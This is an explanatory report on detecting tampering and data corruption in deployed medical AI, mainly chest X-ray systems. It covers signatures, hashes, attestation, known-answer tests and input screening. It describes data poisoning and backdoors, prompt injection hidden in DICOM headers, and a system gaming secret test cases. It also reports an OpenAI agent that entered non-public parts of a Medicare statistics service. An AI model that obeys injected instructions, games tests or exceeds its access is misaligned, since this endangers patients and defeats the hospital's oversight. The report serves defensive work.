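# Detecting Tampering and Data Corruption in Deployed Medical AI

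## Where a medical AI system can be altered or corrupted

A clinical AI system is software that takes in patient data, such as an X-ray image or blood results, and returns a finding, a risk score or text for clinicians to use. Most current systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to thousands or millions of past cases and the model then computes an answer for each new patient. Developers and hospitals test a system before it goes into use, but those tests lose their value if the system, or the data flowing through it, later differs from what they tested. The tests also fail if they could not reveal a fault that was already there.

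Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a medical AI system's inputs, model, settings or outputs. Data corruption is accidental damage to data or to their meaning, such as a changed unit, a lost field or a faulty image conversion. Either can occur without triggering an error message, and often the only symptom is a wrong result that looks ordinary.

AI for chest X-rays is a good example because it is already common. English hospitals take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. By June 2026, half of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, had AI for chest X-rays, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), and the government wants it in every trust by 2029.

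### One chest X-ray, step by step

When a patient with a cough and a fever has an X-ray, the scanner saves the image in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. The file holds the pixels and labelled fields such as the patient's name and hospital number, the body part, and the machine's settings. The radiographer can accidentally pick the wrong name from a list, which saves a flawless image under another patient's name. An attacker can also corrupt the data deliberately through sensor spoofing, which means feeding in a false signal in place of the real measurement. The review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* lists sensor spoofing among the threats to data collection.

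The file then travels to the PACS, the hospital system that stores and distributes medical images. Routing software uses the labelled fields to decide which AI product should get the image. If a transfer between two archives drops the field that records the view, a side-on X-ray can go to a model built for frontal ones. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that attackers can use C-STORE, the DICOM command for storing a file, to insert falsified records if a server does not check authorisation.

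Preprocessing software usually shrinks an image to a fixed size and rescales its brightness before the model receives it. In X-ray files, high pixel values can mean either white or black, depending on the convention used. A converter that ignores the field recording the convention can give the model an inverted image. An attacker can also exploit the resizing. Many resizing methods sample only some of the original pixels, so someone who alters just those pixels can make an image that looks normal at full size but turns into a different one at the model's input size. Security researchers call this a scaling attack.

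The model itself consists of a file of numbers (the weights) and the code that runs it. An engineer installing an update can load last year's weights by mistake. Someone with write access to the server can install their own weights to cause wrong diagnoses or steal patient data. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) accounts for the risk that weights or loading code contain hidden logic that sends patient data out of the hospital.

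The model computes a score for each image, say between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the hospital marks everything above 0.30 for urgent reading, and this patient's X-ray scores 0.42, which puts it at the top of the radiologist's list. If a software update resets the threshold to a factory value of 0.50, the same image with the same score goes to the bottom. An administrator who wanted to hide pneumonias could make the same change by hand. Inspecting the image and the model would not reveal the problem, because both are sound.

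Finally, the result can be altered before it reaches the clinician. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals. It writes results back into the PACS, the same archive that supplied the image, as a structured report or as outlines on the image. Anyone who can alter files stored there can therefore change the result, even if the model is sound.

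An accidental error at the report step has already reached a patient, though the software summarised documents rather than reading images. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, published in the newsletter rationals, describes a healthy man in London who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025. An AI tool had summarised his hospital visit for tonsillitis as likely angina and added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. A staff member had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

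Real paths can be longer than this one. In NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot*, trusts send images to a shared platform, which forwards each one to the product for that disease and body part and receives the interpreted image back. Every extra transfer adds a place where a field can go missing or an account can have too many rights.

### Faults from training and faults from use

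The faults described so far arise after deployment. Others enter during training and are already in the model's weights when it is deployed. Some are accidents, such as a script that swaps two columns of labels. Data poisoning is deliberate. Someone places harmful examples in the training data so that the model learns a fault, and in laboratory studies a few hundred examples have often been enough. Poisoning can make a model worse overall or only for one group of patients. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model can perform normally on every input without the trigger.

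Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how they relate to the outcome, and it can happen without an attacker or a corrupted file. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a disease model trained when the disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. It also describes how a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do. The model can still rank patients correctly while every probability is too low, so a threshold that worked in the first hospital misses sick patients in the second. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* lists scanner upgrades and new imaging protocols among the reasons a model loses accuracy.

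When a hospital retrains its model on its own recent cases, data from routine use becomes training data, so an attacker with access to a live system can influence the model's weights. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe a scenario in which an attacker with PACS access adds altered images to the archive, knowing that the next retraining round will collect them.

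These causes can be very hard to tell apart from results alone. Suppose a hospital notices that its system misses pneumonia more often in patients over 75 than in younger ones. Any of the following could explain the difference.

| Cause | How it could produce the missed pneumonias | Do the installed model and settings match the approved version? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone has raised the threshold for that age group | No |
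| Data corruption | The converter serving the geriatric ward turns X-rays into negatives | Yes, but the images are damaged |
| Drift | The hospital now admits frailer patients, whose X-rays resemble few in the training data | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Before training, someone labelled older patients' pneumonias as normal | Yes, because the fault predates approval |
| Backdoor | The model ignores pneumonia when a small mark appears in the corner, and only the portable scanner for bed-bound patients prints that mark | Yes, because the fault predates approval |

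The hospital's monthly accuracy figures could be identical in all five cases. Uneven performance across patient groups also has a ready explanation, since health care often serves some groups worse than others. Abtahi and colleagues argue that a trigger tied to a patient characteristic would look like bias, which would delay any search for sabotage.

### Who could make the change

An insider who wants to corrupt a medical AI system already has an account. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators as people whose normal work lets them add to training data. In their model, these people cannot touch the code or the running system. A PACS or server administrator can touch both, and may be able to change images, thresholds and weights without adding any training cases. Imaging systems were slow to restrict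 such access. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer report in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020) that until 2004 the DICOM standard gave a diagnostic workstation no way to pass the user's identity to the PACS server. They also warn that when hospitals keep several systems' data on common storage, one infected machine with unlimited write access can damage far more than the image archive.

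A supplier can affect the most hospitals because it provides the model weights and updates, which hospitals usually install on trust. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned model from a vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

Many imaging servers are easy for an outside intruder to get into. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet for DICOM services and, after discarding many decoys and other false hits, counted 3,979 vulnerable ones. All of them accepted unencrypted connections without a login, and 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely. The researchers never tried to read or insert a record, so the count measures exposure, and the number of servers that have been abused remains unknown.

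Some of the same group also ran decoy imaging servers for 424 days and recorded 67 attacks related to medical systems, from only 15 addresses (Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues, 2026, *DICOMHawk*). During an 86-day comparison period, the decoys logged four connection tests and five database searches, which fits people looking for data to steal better than people trying to change a diagnosis.

The newest addition is the AI agent, software built on a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out through other programs. Its reach depends on the accounts a hospital gives it. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that an agent with broad access to health records could end up modifying doctors' orders. It cites a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey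 was done for Imprivata, a digital security company, which has an interest in the result.

An outsider could steer a hospital's AI agent by planting instructions in data it processes, a technique known as prompt injection. Brendan Kelly, a radiology researcher, has said these instructions could be hidden in the header fields of DICOM files, MedicalExpo reported. He proposes cutting an agent's permissions to the level of whoever wrote the text it has just read.

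AI agents can also exceed their limits without an attacker's involvement. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing routine research on medicine spending got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to ICT&health's *AI-agenten hacken zorgsystemen om gegevens te vinden*. The Australian government said the service had no link to claims, payments or individual patients' data.

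### Documented, demonstrated and modelled threats

Hospitals have plenty of experience with security breaches. In March 2021, criminals used a phishing attack to infect a workstation of Ireland's health service with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, according to a talk by Kelly that the journalist Behrends covered. In 2024, a ransomware group attacked Synnovis, a laboratory partner of the NHS, and stole patient data. Scroxton (2026) reported in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* that trusts were still coming forward two years later. Insiders cause breaches too. An employee at a Johns Hopkins hospital uploaded a spreadsheet covering more than 3,100 patients to an unapproved AI tool, according to CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* (2026). People lost access to data or lost their privacy in these cases, but none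 of the reports describes anyone altering a diagnostic model's output.

Searches of news and web pages in October 2026 found no confirmed case of someone maliciously altering a clinical AI system in use. The one claim they found, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), describes a "confirmed" attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in the East of England, in which an intruder supposedly altered some 340 to 400 images over six weeks. The page has no named author and identifies neither the trust nor the vendor. It mentions notices to three public bodies, but no statement from those bodies, a trust or the press supports its account. The report should not count as evidence that such attacks happen.

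The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring, because a hospital cannot report incidents it has no way to detect. PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* reported that Epic Systems, a large supplier of health records software, recently found configurations of its patient portal that let someone view records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. That flaw involved viewing records, not altering them, but it shows that an audit trail can be incomplete even when it contains nothing suspicious.

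Researchers have gone much further in experiments than any known attacker has in practice. University of Pittsburgh researchers falsified mammograms and fooled both a cancer-detection model and human radiologists, according to UPMC's *Cancer-Spotting AI and Human Experts Can Be Fooled by Image-Tampering Attacks* (2021), and later work with synthetic X-rays had similar success. A team at NYU Langone Health poisoned medical language models and found that the most popular open benchmarks did not detect the poisoning. These studies show that the attacks work once someone has the necessary access, but not how likely anyone is to gain that access or want it.

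The most alarming scenarios are hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight, including the PACS attack and the poisoned vendor model, and label them as projections and "not documented incidents". They rate their confidence as medium for five, low for three and high for none. Abtahi said no when Karolinska Institutet asked whether such poisoning was happening in health care now. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes another hypothetical attack, in which criminals demand money after corrupting a small share of a hospital's images, instead of locking its files as they would today.

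Accidents and drift, by contrast, have been documented. One example is the invented diabetes diagnosis. Another comes from a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury, summarised by Guan and colleagues, in which the models continued to rank patients well while their predicted risks moved away from the true rates. On present evidence, a hospital is much more likely to encounter faults like these than deliberate tampering, but many of the same checks can detect both.

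### Why the order of the checks matters

The available checks differ greatly in how much effort they take and how much a result proves. An integrity check takes seconds and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a file is identical to its approved version. It would catch the swapped weights and the edited threshold immediately, but it cannot detect poisoning in a model that the hospital unknowingly approved. Screening each incoming image takes somewhat more effort, and the result is usually a matter of degree, since an unusual X-ray may be damaged or may simply come from an unusual patient. Monitoring needs enough cases to distinguish a shift from chance, and even then it can show that something changed without identifying what.

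Beyond that point, the work gets expensive. Inspecting a model for a backdoor requires specialists and often access to the weights, which a supplier may refuse, and a clean result does not rule out a backdoor. Validation on outside data requires another institution's cases, experts to establish the right answers, and computers that the developer does not control.

Doing the quick checks first also makes the slower ones easier to interpret. If three months of monitoring show a rise in missed pneumonias and nobody has confirmed that the threshold is still 0.30, the hospital cannot tell whether its patients changed or the threshold in the settings file did.

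## Checking that images, models and results are unchanged

Hospitals and manufacturers can use hashes, message authentication codes or digital signatures to show that a file is identical to an approved version. Each method reduces the file to a short value that a computer can check later. The methods differ in who can produce a valid value, so some protect only against accidental changes, while others also protect against an intruder.

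### What each tool proves

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of the character 5 begins with ef2d127d, and that of the character 8 begins with 2c624232. Because similar files have unrelated hashes, a mismatch doesn't show whether one pixel changed or all of them.

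A hospital computes a file's hash when it approves the file, stores the value, and computes the hash again to check the file later. If the two values match, the hospital can treat the file as unchanged, because nobody knows how to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Researchers made such pairs for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017. With either of these older functions, someone could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one approved, and swap in the other later.

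Hashing requires no secret, so an intruder who replaces a file can also compute the replacement's hash and overwrite the stored one. A list of hashes on the same server as the files will reveal corruption from a failing disk or a botched update, but to detect tampering, the hospital has to keep the list somewhere the intruder cannot change it.

A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender runs the file and the key through a function and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key to check that the results match. An intruder without the key cannot produce a matching code for an altered file. However, any machine that can check a code can also make one. If forty workstations need to check images, they all hold the key, and an intruder on any of them can forge a code for an altered image.

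A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The signer hashes the file and computes a signature from the hash using a private key that it never shares. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. The receiver must also know whose public key it is, so it relies on a certificate, a small file in which a trusted body, the certification authority, confirms who owns the key. The certificate is valid until an expiry date.

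| Tool | Who can produce a valid value | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Anyone | The file is identical to the one that gave the stored hash |
| Message authentication code | Anyone with the shared key | Someone with the key made the code, and the file has not changed since |
| Digital signature | Only the holder of the private key | That holder signed this exact content, and it has not changed since |

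### Signatures on images

DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. A proposal to update their wording, DICOM (2025), describes how a scanner makes one:

1. The scanner's software chooses which fields to protect and writes a list of them into the file.
2. It strings those fields together in order, each with its label and data type.
3. It hashes the result and signs the hash with the scanner's private key.
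4. It stores the signature in the image's header, along with the name of the hash function, the date and the scanner's certificate.

The signature therefore travels inside the image file. To check it, the receiving software reads the list, joins the listed fields, hashes them and tests the signature with the public key in the certificate. If anyone has altered or removed a listed field, the values are extremely unlikely to match, as LEADTOOLS's *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures* explains. The receiver must also confirm that it trusts whoever issued the certificate. Otherwise an intruder could alter an image, sign it with a new key and enclose a homemade certificate.

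Under the scanner profile in DICOM (2024), a signature must cover at least the pixels and the fields describing them, the equipment details, and the identifiers of the image, study and series. This includes the field that records whether high pixel values mean black or white, so editing it would break the signature. The patient's name and hospital number are not required, though a manufacturer may add them. If it doesn't, someone can put another patient's name on an X-ray and the signature will still verify.

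DICOM also has an approval signature, which a technician or physician adds after looking at the image. It must cover every field whose value that person can verify, such as those shown on screen, which would normally include the patient's name. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, keeps both kinds of signature.

Archives create the opposite problem, because routine filing can invalidate a genuine image's signature. Under the storage rules in DICOM (2026), an archive may overwrite the patient ID and the study and series identifiers to fit its own records. A scanner's signature has to cover the study and series identifiers, so changing either one invalidates it. The signature check can therefore reject genuine images as well as accept relabelled ones.

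What happens to signatures after that depends on the archive. The same storage rules define three levels of support for archives that keep all fields:

- At level 1, the archive may lose signatures and does not replace them.
- At level 2, it checks incoming signatures and adds its own before sending an image on. The receiver then has to trust the archive, since it can no longer check the scanner's signature.
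- At level 3, it preserves the original signatures. The bit-preserving profile in DICOM (2026) requires it to return every value exactly as it arrived.

DICOM (2019) requires manufacturers to declare in a product's conformance statement when the product preserves, verifies or replaces signatures, so a hospital can check this before buying.

Signing each image separately also fails to detect missing images. One CT or MRI examination can consist of thousands of slices in separate files, and if someone deletes the three that show a tumour, every remaining signature still verifies. Prabhu, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Data Integrity of Radiology Images Over an Insecure Network Using AES Technique*, tried to protect the whole stack at once. Their software averaged the values along parallel lines through all the slices to produce one artificial X-ray, which it sent in encrypted form with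 the scan. The receiver recomputed the artificial X-ray from the slices and compared the two.

They tested the method on 60 CT and MRI datasets by adding a slice, deleting a slice or shifting pixel values by 10 units. All three changes showed up in each of the ten datasets for which they published figures. But with averaging, a rise in one slice can cancel out an equal fall in another. A signed list of every slice's hash would be simpler and exact. DICOM already supports this, because a document that refers to images can include a hash for each one and can itself be signed.

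### Why few hospitals use them

In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues wrote that very few scanners could sign images and that hospitals did not commonly use signatures inside their own networks. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed images in hospital archives since then. The current signature profile, DICOM (2026), still allows signing with MD5 and SHA-1. It also requires a certificate format from 1993, which Zhang and colleagues say most certification authorities no longer support. If many hospitals were signing images, somebody would probably have had to fix the profile years ago, so little seems to have changed since 2020.

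DCMTK, a DICOM toolkit from the German institute OFFIS, already includes the scanner profile, as OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* shows. But according to Eichelberg and colleagues, the obstacle is that hospitals have little reason to ask for signatures while most of their other devices cannot read them, so manufacturers have little reason to build the feature.

Managing the keys is also hard work. Every device that signs needs its own private key and certificate, and every device that checks signatures needs an up-to-date list of trusted signers. A hospital with 300 devices and two-year certificates would have to replace about three certificates a week. In 2020 there was no well-accepted standard for automating this in a PACS, and DICOM leaves issuing certificates to each site's policy.

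Signatures also typically expire after a few years, because certificates lapse and computers get better at breaking old methods. But radiologists may want to compare an X-ray with one from ten years ago. Eichelberg and colleagues discuss three remedies. Signing every image again before the old signature expires is impractical for a large archive. A hospital can instead send the image's hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the date, but that signature also expires and may need a fresh timestamp. Publishing the hash on a blockchain does not require a trusted third party.

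The most serious weakness is that an intruder can delete the signature. As long as a hospital handles both signed and unsigned images, an unsigned one arouses no suspicion. To catch such deletions, once each scanner signs everything it produces, the archive should raise an alarm for any unsigned image labeled as coming from that scanner.

For scanners that cannot sign images, Eichelberg and colleagues mention a proposal to put a very small computer between the scanner and the archive to sign each image as it passes. This is probably the most realistic option for older equipment, but an image altered between the scanner and the small computer would still get a valid signature.

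### Watermarks

A watermark is information hidden in an image's pixels, which makes it harder to remove than a signature. A "fragile" watermark becomes invalid when anyone modifies the image, and a "robust" one survives changes such as compression. Both normally alter the image, which radiologists rarely accept. *Reversible Region of Non-Interest (RONI) Watermarking for Authentication of DICOM Images* (2011) deals with this by placing the watermark outside the area that matters for diagnosis and using a method that can restore the original pixels exactly.

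Eichelberg and colleagues warn that if only some training images carry watermarks, a model may learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. They also point out that watermarking has no standard, so one manufacturer's software cannot interpret another's watermarks.

Zero watermarking extracts features from an image without changing it, combines them with a logo and stores the result with a trusted party. In *Zero Watermarking*, Roček, Javorník and colleagues (2021) tested four such methods on abdominal CT scans. They erased a tumour by gradually painting healthy tissue over it, and then removed organs. The methods give a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, instead of the yes or no that a signature gives. One slightly altered image scored 0.99978.

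Swapped images were the hardest to detect. When the researchers replaced an image with a neighbouring slice, or even with the same body part from another patient, the scores stayed rather high. A watermark for each slice can help locate an edit in a long series, but a hash shows whether anything changed more reliably and with less computation.

### Images in transit

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, protects data travelling between two machines. They agree on temporary secret keys, encrypt the data and attach an authentication code to each piece. If someone alters a piece on the way, the code no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. Since 2000, DICOM has described how to use TLS.

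An imaging archive should require a certificate from the sender as well as presenting its own. Websites usually authenticate only the server, but if an archive does the same, anyone who can reach it can open an encrypted connection and store a false record.

Hospitals have been slow to turn TLS on. The paper *CT-GAN* (2019) reports that its team found unencrypted image traffic while testing a hospital's security and asked the PACS supplier about it. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, replied that its hospitals did not encrypt because "it is not common practice". In 2026 Yaben and colleagues installed four PACS servers and two image viewers from five manufacturers. None of the products required a login for DICOM connections, and none encrypted files in storage or in transit. A gateway can add TLS to older machines, but TLS protects images only in transit, not from an intruder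 inside the archive.

### The model and its settings

The same tools work on the AI product itself, though a common mistake is to check too little of it. Hospitals face fewer obstacles here because the product's files change only when someone installs an update, so routine edits don't break their signatures.

Suppose a hospital approves version 4.2 of a chest X-ray product that flags every image scoring above 0.50. Four components determine its output: the weights, the preprocessing code, a settings file with the threshold, and a label map, which is a table linking each of the model's outputs to the name of a finding. The manufacturer signs a list containing the version number and the hash of each component. The hospital checks the installed product against this list every night.

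One night the settings file contains a threshold of 0.80. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Component | Hash in the signed list | Hash on the server | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Yes |
| Preprocessing code | a93b… | a93b… | Yes |
| Label map | 04df… | 04df… | Yes |
| Settings file | e862… (threshold 0.50) | 51b7… (threshold 0.80) | No |

After the threshold is raised, a patient whose X-ray scores 0.65 is missed, although the same score would have been flagged the day before. A check that hashes only the weights does not detect this change, because the weights are the same. Whoever changed the threshold cannot hide it by writing the new hash into the signed list, because the list's signature would then fail verification.

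The check can go wrong in several ways even with a complete list. Some products keep the threshold in a database instead of a file, so the hospital has to export the value before hashing it. Last year's release also has a valid signature, so if an engineer installs it by mistake, it will pass the check unless the software compares its version number with the one the hospital approved. If a hospital sets its own threshold, the manufacturer's signature cannot cover it, and the hospital has to sign its own list.

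A signed list of this kind resembles a software bill of materials, an inventory of every software component in a device. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to provide one, according to IntuitionLabs, a vendor. The inventory's main use is to show which products contain a component with a newly discovered flaw. An inventory of names and versions can show that the files on a hospital's server are the approved ones only if it also has hashes and a signature. In its 2026 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates these devices, expects manufacturers to address key security controls but does not mandate specific technical measures (DLA Piper, 2026).

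The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry body, wants to extend the idea to an AI bill of materials that shows where a device's algorithms come from. Digital Health Insights' *HSCC teases 2026 AI cybersecurity guidance* (2025) reports that 115 organisations worked on the voluntary plans and that the inventory is meant to counter data poisoning. That seems optimistic, because an inventory could help a hospital find every product trained on a poisoned dataset only after somebody had discovered the poisoning.

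### Attestation and logs

All these checks run on a computer, and an intruder who controls that computer can make the checking program report a match every night. Hardware attestation moves part of the job to a security chip that ordinary software cannot rewrite. When the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines it with the value it already holds:

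new value = hash(old value followed by the new component's hash)

The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they started. A separate machine then sends the server a random number, and the chip signs the number and its stored value together. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. If the signed value matches the one for the approved software, the server started with that software.

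Many servers measure only the operating system, so the start-up chain has to extend to the AI product, including its weights and settings. Attestation usually shows the software's state when it was loaded, so an intruder who later changes the threshold in memory may go unnoticed. Every legitimate update also changes the expected value, so someone has to keep the list of approved values current.

Logs need protection too, since someone who alters a setting may also want to erase the record of it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Editing entry 500 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 501. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute the hashes in every later entry, so the hospital should regularly send the newest hash to a separate system. If someone later rewrites earlier entries, the recomputed hash won't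 match the one saved there.

DICOM defines a common format for audit messages, so many devices can report to one log server. Eichelberg and colleagues caution that such a server is a very attractive target. Software can also fail to log an event, as happened with Epic's patient portal, and no method of chaining can recover an event that was never logged.

### Results

A false report can do as much harm as a false image. DICOM has a signature for structured reports, the format in which many AI products return their findings. The report profile in DICOM (2026) requires this signature to cover the report's content, the equipment details, the time of the observation and the references to the images on which the report is based. When someone marks the report as verified, a signature must also cover who verified it and when. A hospital could have the AI product sign its draft and the radiologist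 sign the verified version. If anyone altered the finding afterwards, the signature check would fail.

The minimum list again leaves out the patient's name and number, so the hospital should ask for them. Recording the hash of the image and the version of the signed component list in each report also helps, because an investigator can then tell months later which image and settings produced the finding.

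A DICOM signature protects a finding only while it stays in the imaging system. If other software copies the finding into the patient's health record as plain text, the signature is not copied with it, so the copy needs its own check. An intruder who takes over the AI server can also make it sign false reports with its real key. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents its theft but not this misuse.

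### Known-answer tests

Hashes cover only the items someone listed. A known-answer test checks the system's behavior by regularly rerunning a fixed case with a recorded correct output. The hospital selects perhaps 50 old cases, runs them through the approved system and keeps those whose results experts confirm. It records the score, finding and decision for each. It then runs the same cases through the live system, from archive to report, every night and after every update.

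Such tests can catch faults that leave every listed file unchanged. For example, an update to a graphics driver or shared software library may alter the calculations, a database entry may override the threshold in the settings file, or a new routing rule may send side-on X-rays to a model meant for frontal ones. Small differences are normal because processors round numbers differently, so the hospital has to set a tolerance. A change in score from 0.6512 to 0.6513 is harmless, but a change to 0.58 needs an explanation. Systems that write text may phrase the same answer differently each time, in which case the hospital has to compare the content, such as the diagnoses listed.

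What the test can detect depends on which cases it includes. If all the cases are obvious ones that score below 0.05 or above 0.95, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changes none of their decisions, and the test passes. A case that scores 0.52 would reveal the change, and one that scores 0.48 would reveal a lowered threshold. The test should include a case just above and a case just below every threshold.

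The hospital must keep the cases secret. An intruder who knew them could program the system to recognise the 50 files and return the recorded answers while handling real patients differently. A manufacturer that knew them could adjust an update until it passed, perhaps without meaning any harm. The test files should therefore look like ordinary examinations and arrive by the ordinary route at varying times, and the hospital should replace some of them regularly.

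This secrecy conflicts with the need to keep invented patients out of real worklists. A label such as "TEST" in the name field would keep them out but would also reveal that they are tests. A better approach is to leave the files unlabelled and have a filter remove their results after the AI system has finished. The filter can use a list of test identifiers stored where the AI system cannot read it.

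Fifty cases are too few to find a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of images at random, the chance that at least one of 50 test cases reveals it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Reaching 95% takes about 300 cases. No number of ordinary cases will expose a backdoor. Replaying recent real cases on a second, separate system would test many more images but would cost more.

### Unchanged but wrong

A valid signature shows that data have not changed since signing, but not that they were correct when signed. If a radiographer picks the wrong patient from the list, the scanner signs the image with the wrong name, and every later signature check succeeds. If the London hospital had signed its AI summaries, the one with the invented diabetes diagnosis would also have passed. So would model weights that were poisoned before signing, or an image that malicious software altered inside the scanner before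 it was signed.

Signing an image in the scanner leaves less time for undetected changes than signing it in the archive an hour later. But a signature cannot reveal a faulty detector or a misplaced patient label. Finding those requires examining the content of the image.

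## Screening each input for corruption and forgery

A hospital can check the content of each case before its AI system returns a result. Written rules come first because they take almost no resources to run and a failed rule usually identifies the fault. A case that passes can then get a statistical score for how unusual it is and, where the risk justifies it, go through a forgery detector.

Guan and colleagues distinguish faults in single cases from drift. Drift usually degrades a model slowly, but one unreadable image or extreme lab result can produce a confident wrong answer immediately. Their list of bad inputs includes missing values, noisy data, inputs unlike the training data and images altered to fool the model. Tests that pool thousands of cases can easily miss one such input.

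### Rules for a single case

Suppose a hospital runs its chest X-ray product alongside a model that predicts kidney failure from a patient's age, weight and blood results. A screening program checks every case before either model receives it.

The program first checks each file's format. An uncompressed X-ray with 2,000 rows, 2,500 columns and two bytes per pixel must hold 10 million bytes of pixel data, so a file cut short by a broken transfer fails this check.

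The program should next check for missing fields. Empty fields are easy to find, but some systems fill gaps with a placeholder, such as a weight of 0, a lab value of 999 or a birth date of 1 January 1900, so the program needs a list of these. It shouldn't silently replace a missing value with the average unless the developers built the model to work that way, because the model would then compute a normal-looking score from an invented number.

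Then the program checks units. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is normally about 80 micromoles per litre, or about 0.9 milligrams per decilitre. If a laboratory switches to the second unit and the model still expects the first, a patient with failing kidneys and a value of 4 appears to have almost no creatinine. The safest rule is to reject any number without a unit.

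Range rules also catch many unit errors. A body temperature of 98.6 is normal in Fahrenheit and impossible in Celsius. But if someone enters a 70-kilogram man's weight in pounds, as 154, a range rule would accept it, because some people do weigh 154 kilograms. Comparing the entry with his weight last month would catch the error. Ranges also need to be set carefully, because the sickest patients have the most extreme results. A potassium level of 7.5 millimoles per litre is rare, but it is an emergency, and a program that discards it as an error could do serious harm. One solution is to set a wide limit that blocks impossible values and a narrower one that only flags unusual values for someone to check.

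For images, the program can also compare the header with the pixels.

| Header field | Check on the pixels | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| High values mean white | The air around the body is dark | An X-ray turned into a negative |
| The view is frontal | A small classifier recognises a frontal view | A side-on X-ray on its way to the wrong model |
| CT scaling values | The air around the body measures about −1,000 | A lost or altered scaling field |
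| Patient's name and number | No other patient's file has the same pixel hash | One image filed under two names |

The CT check works because CT scanners measure density on a fixed scale, in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. The file usually stores different numbers, and software converts them to Hounsfield units by multiplying by one header field and adding another. If air is stored as 24, the multiplier is 1 and the number to add is −1,024, the result is the correct −1,000. If a file converter drops the field for the added number and the software assumes 0, air comes out at 24, slightly denser than water. A model that detects lung disease would then receive images in which the lungs appear to be full of fluid.

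The hospital also has to decide what happens to a case that fails screening. If the worklist software treats "no score" as a score of zero, a damaged X-ray showing pneumonia goes to the bottom of the radiologist's list. A failed case should instead go into the ordinary queue with the reason attached, such as "not analysed: view missing".

Rules catch only the faults their writers anticipated. They accept a badly exposed X-ray with a correct header, or another patient's X-ray if that patient is of similar age and build.

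### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the development data an input is, without anyone having to specify the fault in advance. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance in the model's feature space. Before an image model gives its answer, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, often several hundred of them. Images that the model treats alike get similar features. The method has four steps:

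1. Run a large set of good images through the model and save the features of each.
2. Compute the average of each feature (together written μ) and a table of how the features vary and move together, the covariance matrix (written Σ).
3. For a new image with features x, compute the distance D from D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
4. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

The formula counts distance in units of normal variation and allows for features that usually rise and fall together. Take a model with only two features. Among good images, the first averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the second averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If a and b are the numbers of standard deviations by which a new image differs from the two averages, the formula becomes:

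D² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × a × b + b²) / (1 − 0.8²)

Image A has features of 70 and 30, both two standard deviations above the mean. D² is (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 4.4, and D is 2.1. Image B has features of 70 and 10, so the first is two standard deviations above the mean and the second is two below. D² is (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 40, and D is 6.3. A range rule would treat the two images alike because their features are equally far from the mean. Image B is more unusual because these two features almost never move in opposite directions.

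A hospital can set the threshold at the distance that only 1% of good images exceed. With two features that follow a bell curve, that distance is about 3.0, so image A passes and image B raises an alarm. A department that takes 400 X-rays a day would get about four false alarms a day.

The reference set has to be large. With 500 features, the covariance matrix contains 125,250 different numbers to estimate, and with only 300 reference images the calculation in step 3 is impossible. A single average can fit badly when good images fall into distinct groups, such as healthy and diseased, so some versions compute a separate average for each diagnosis.

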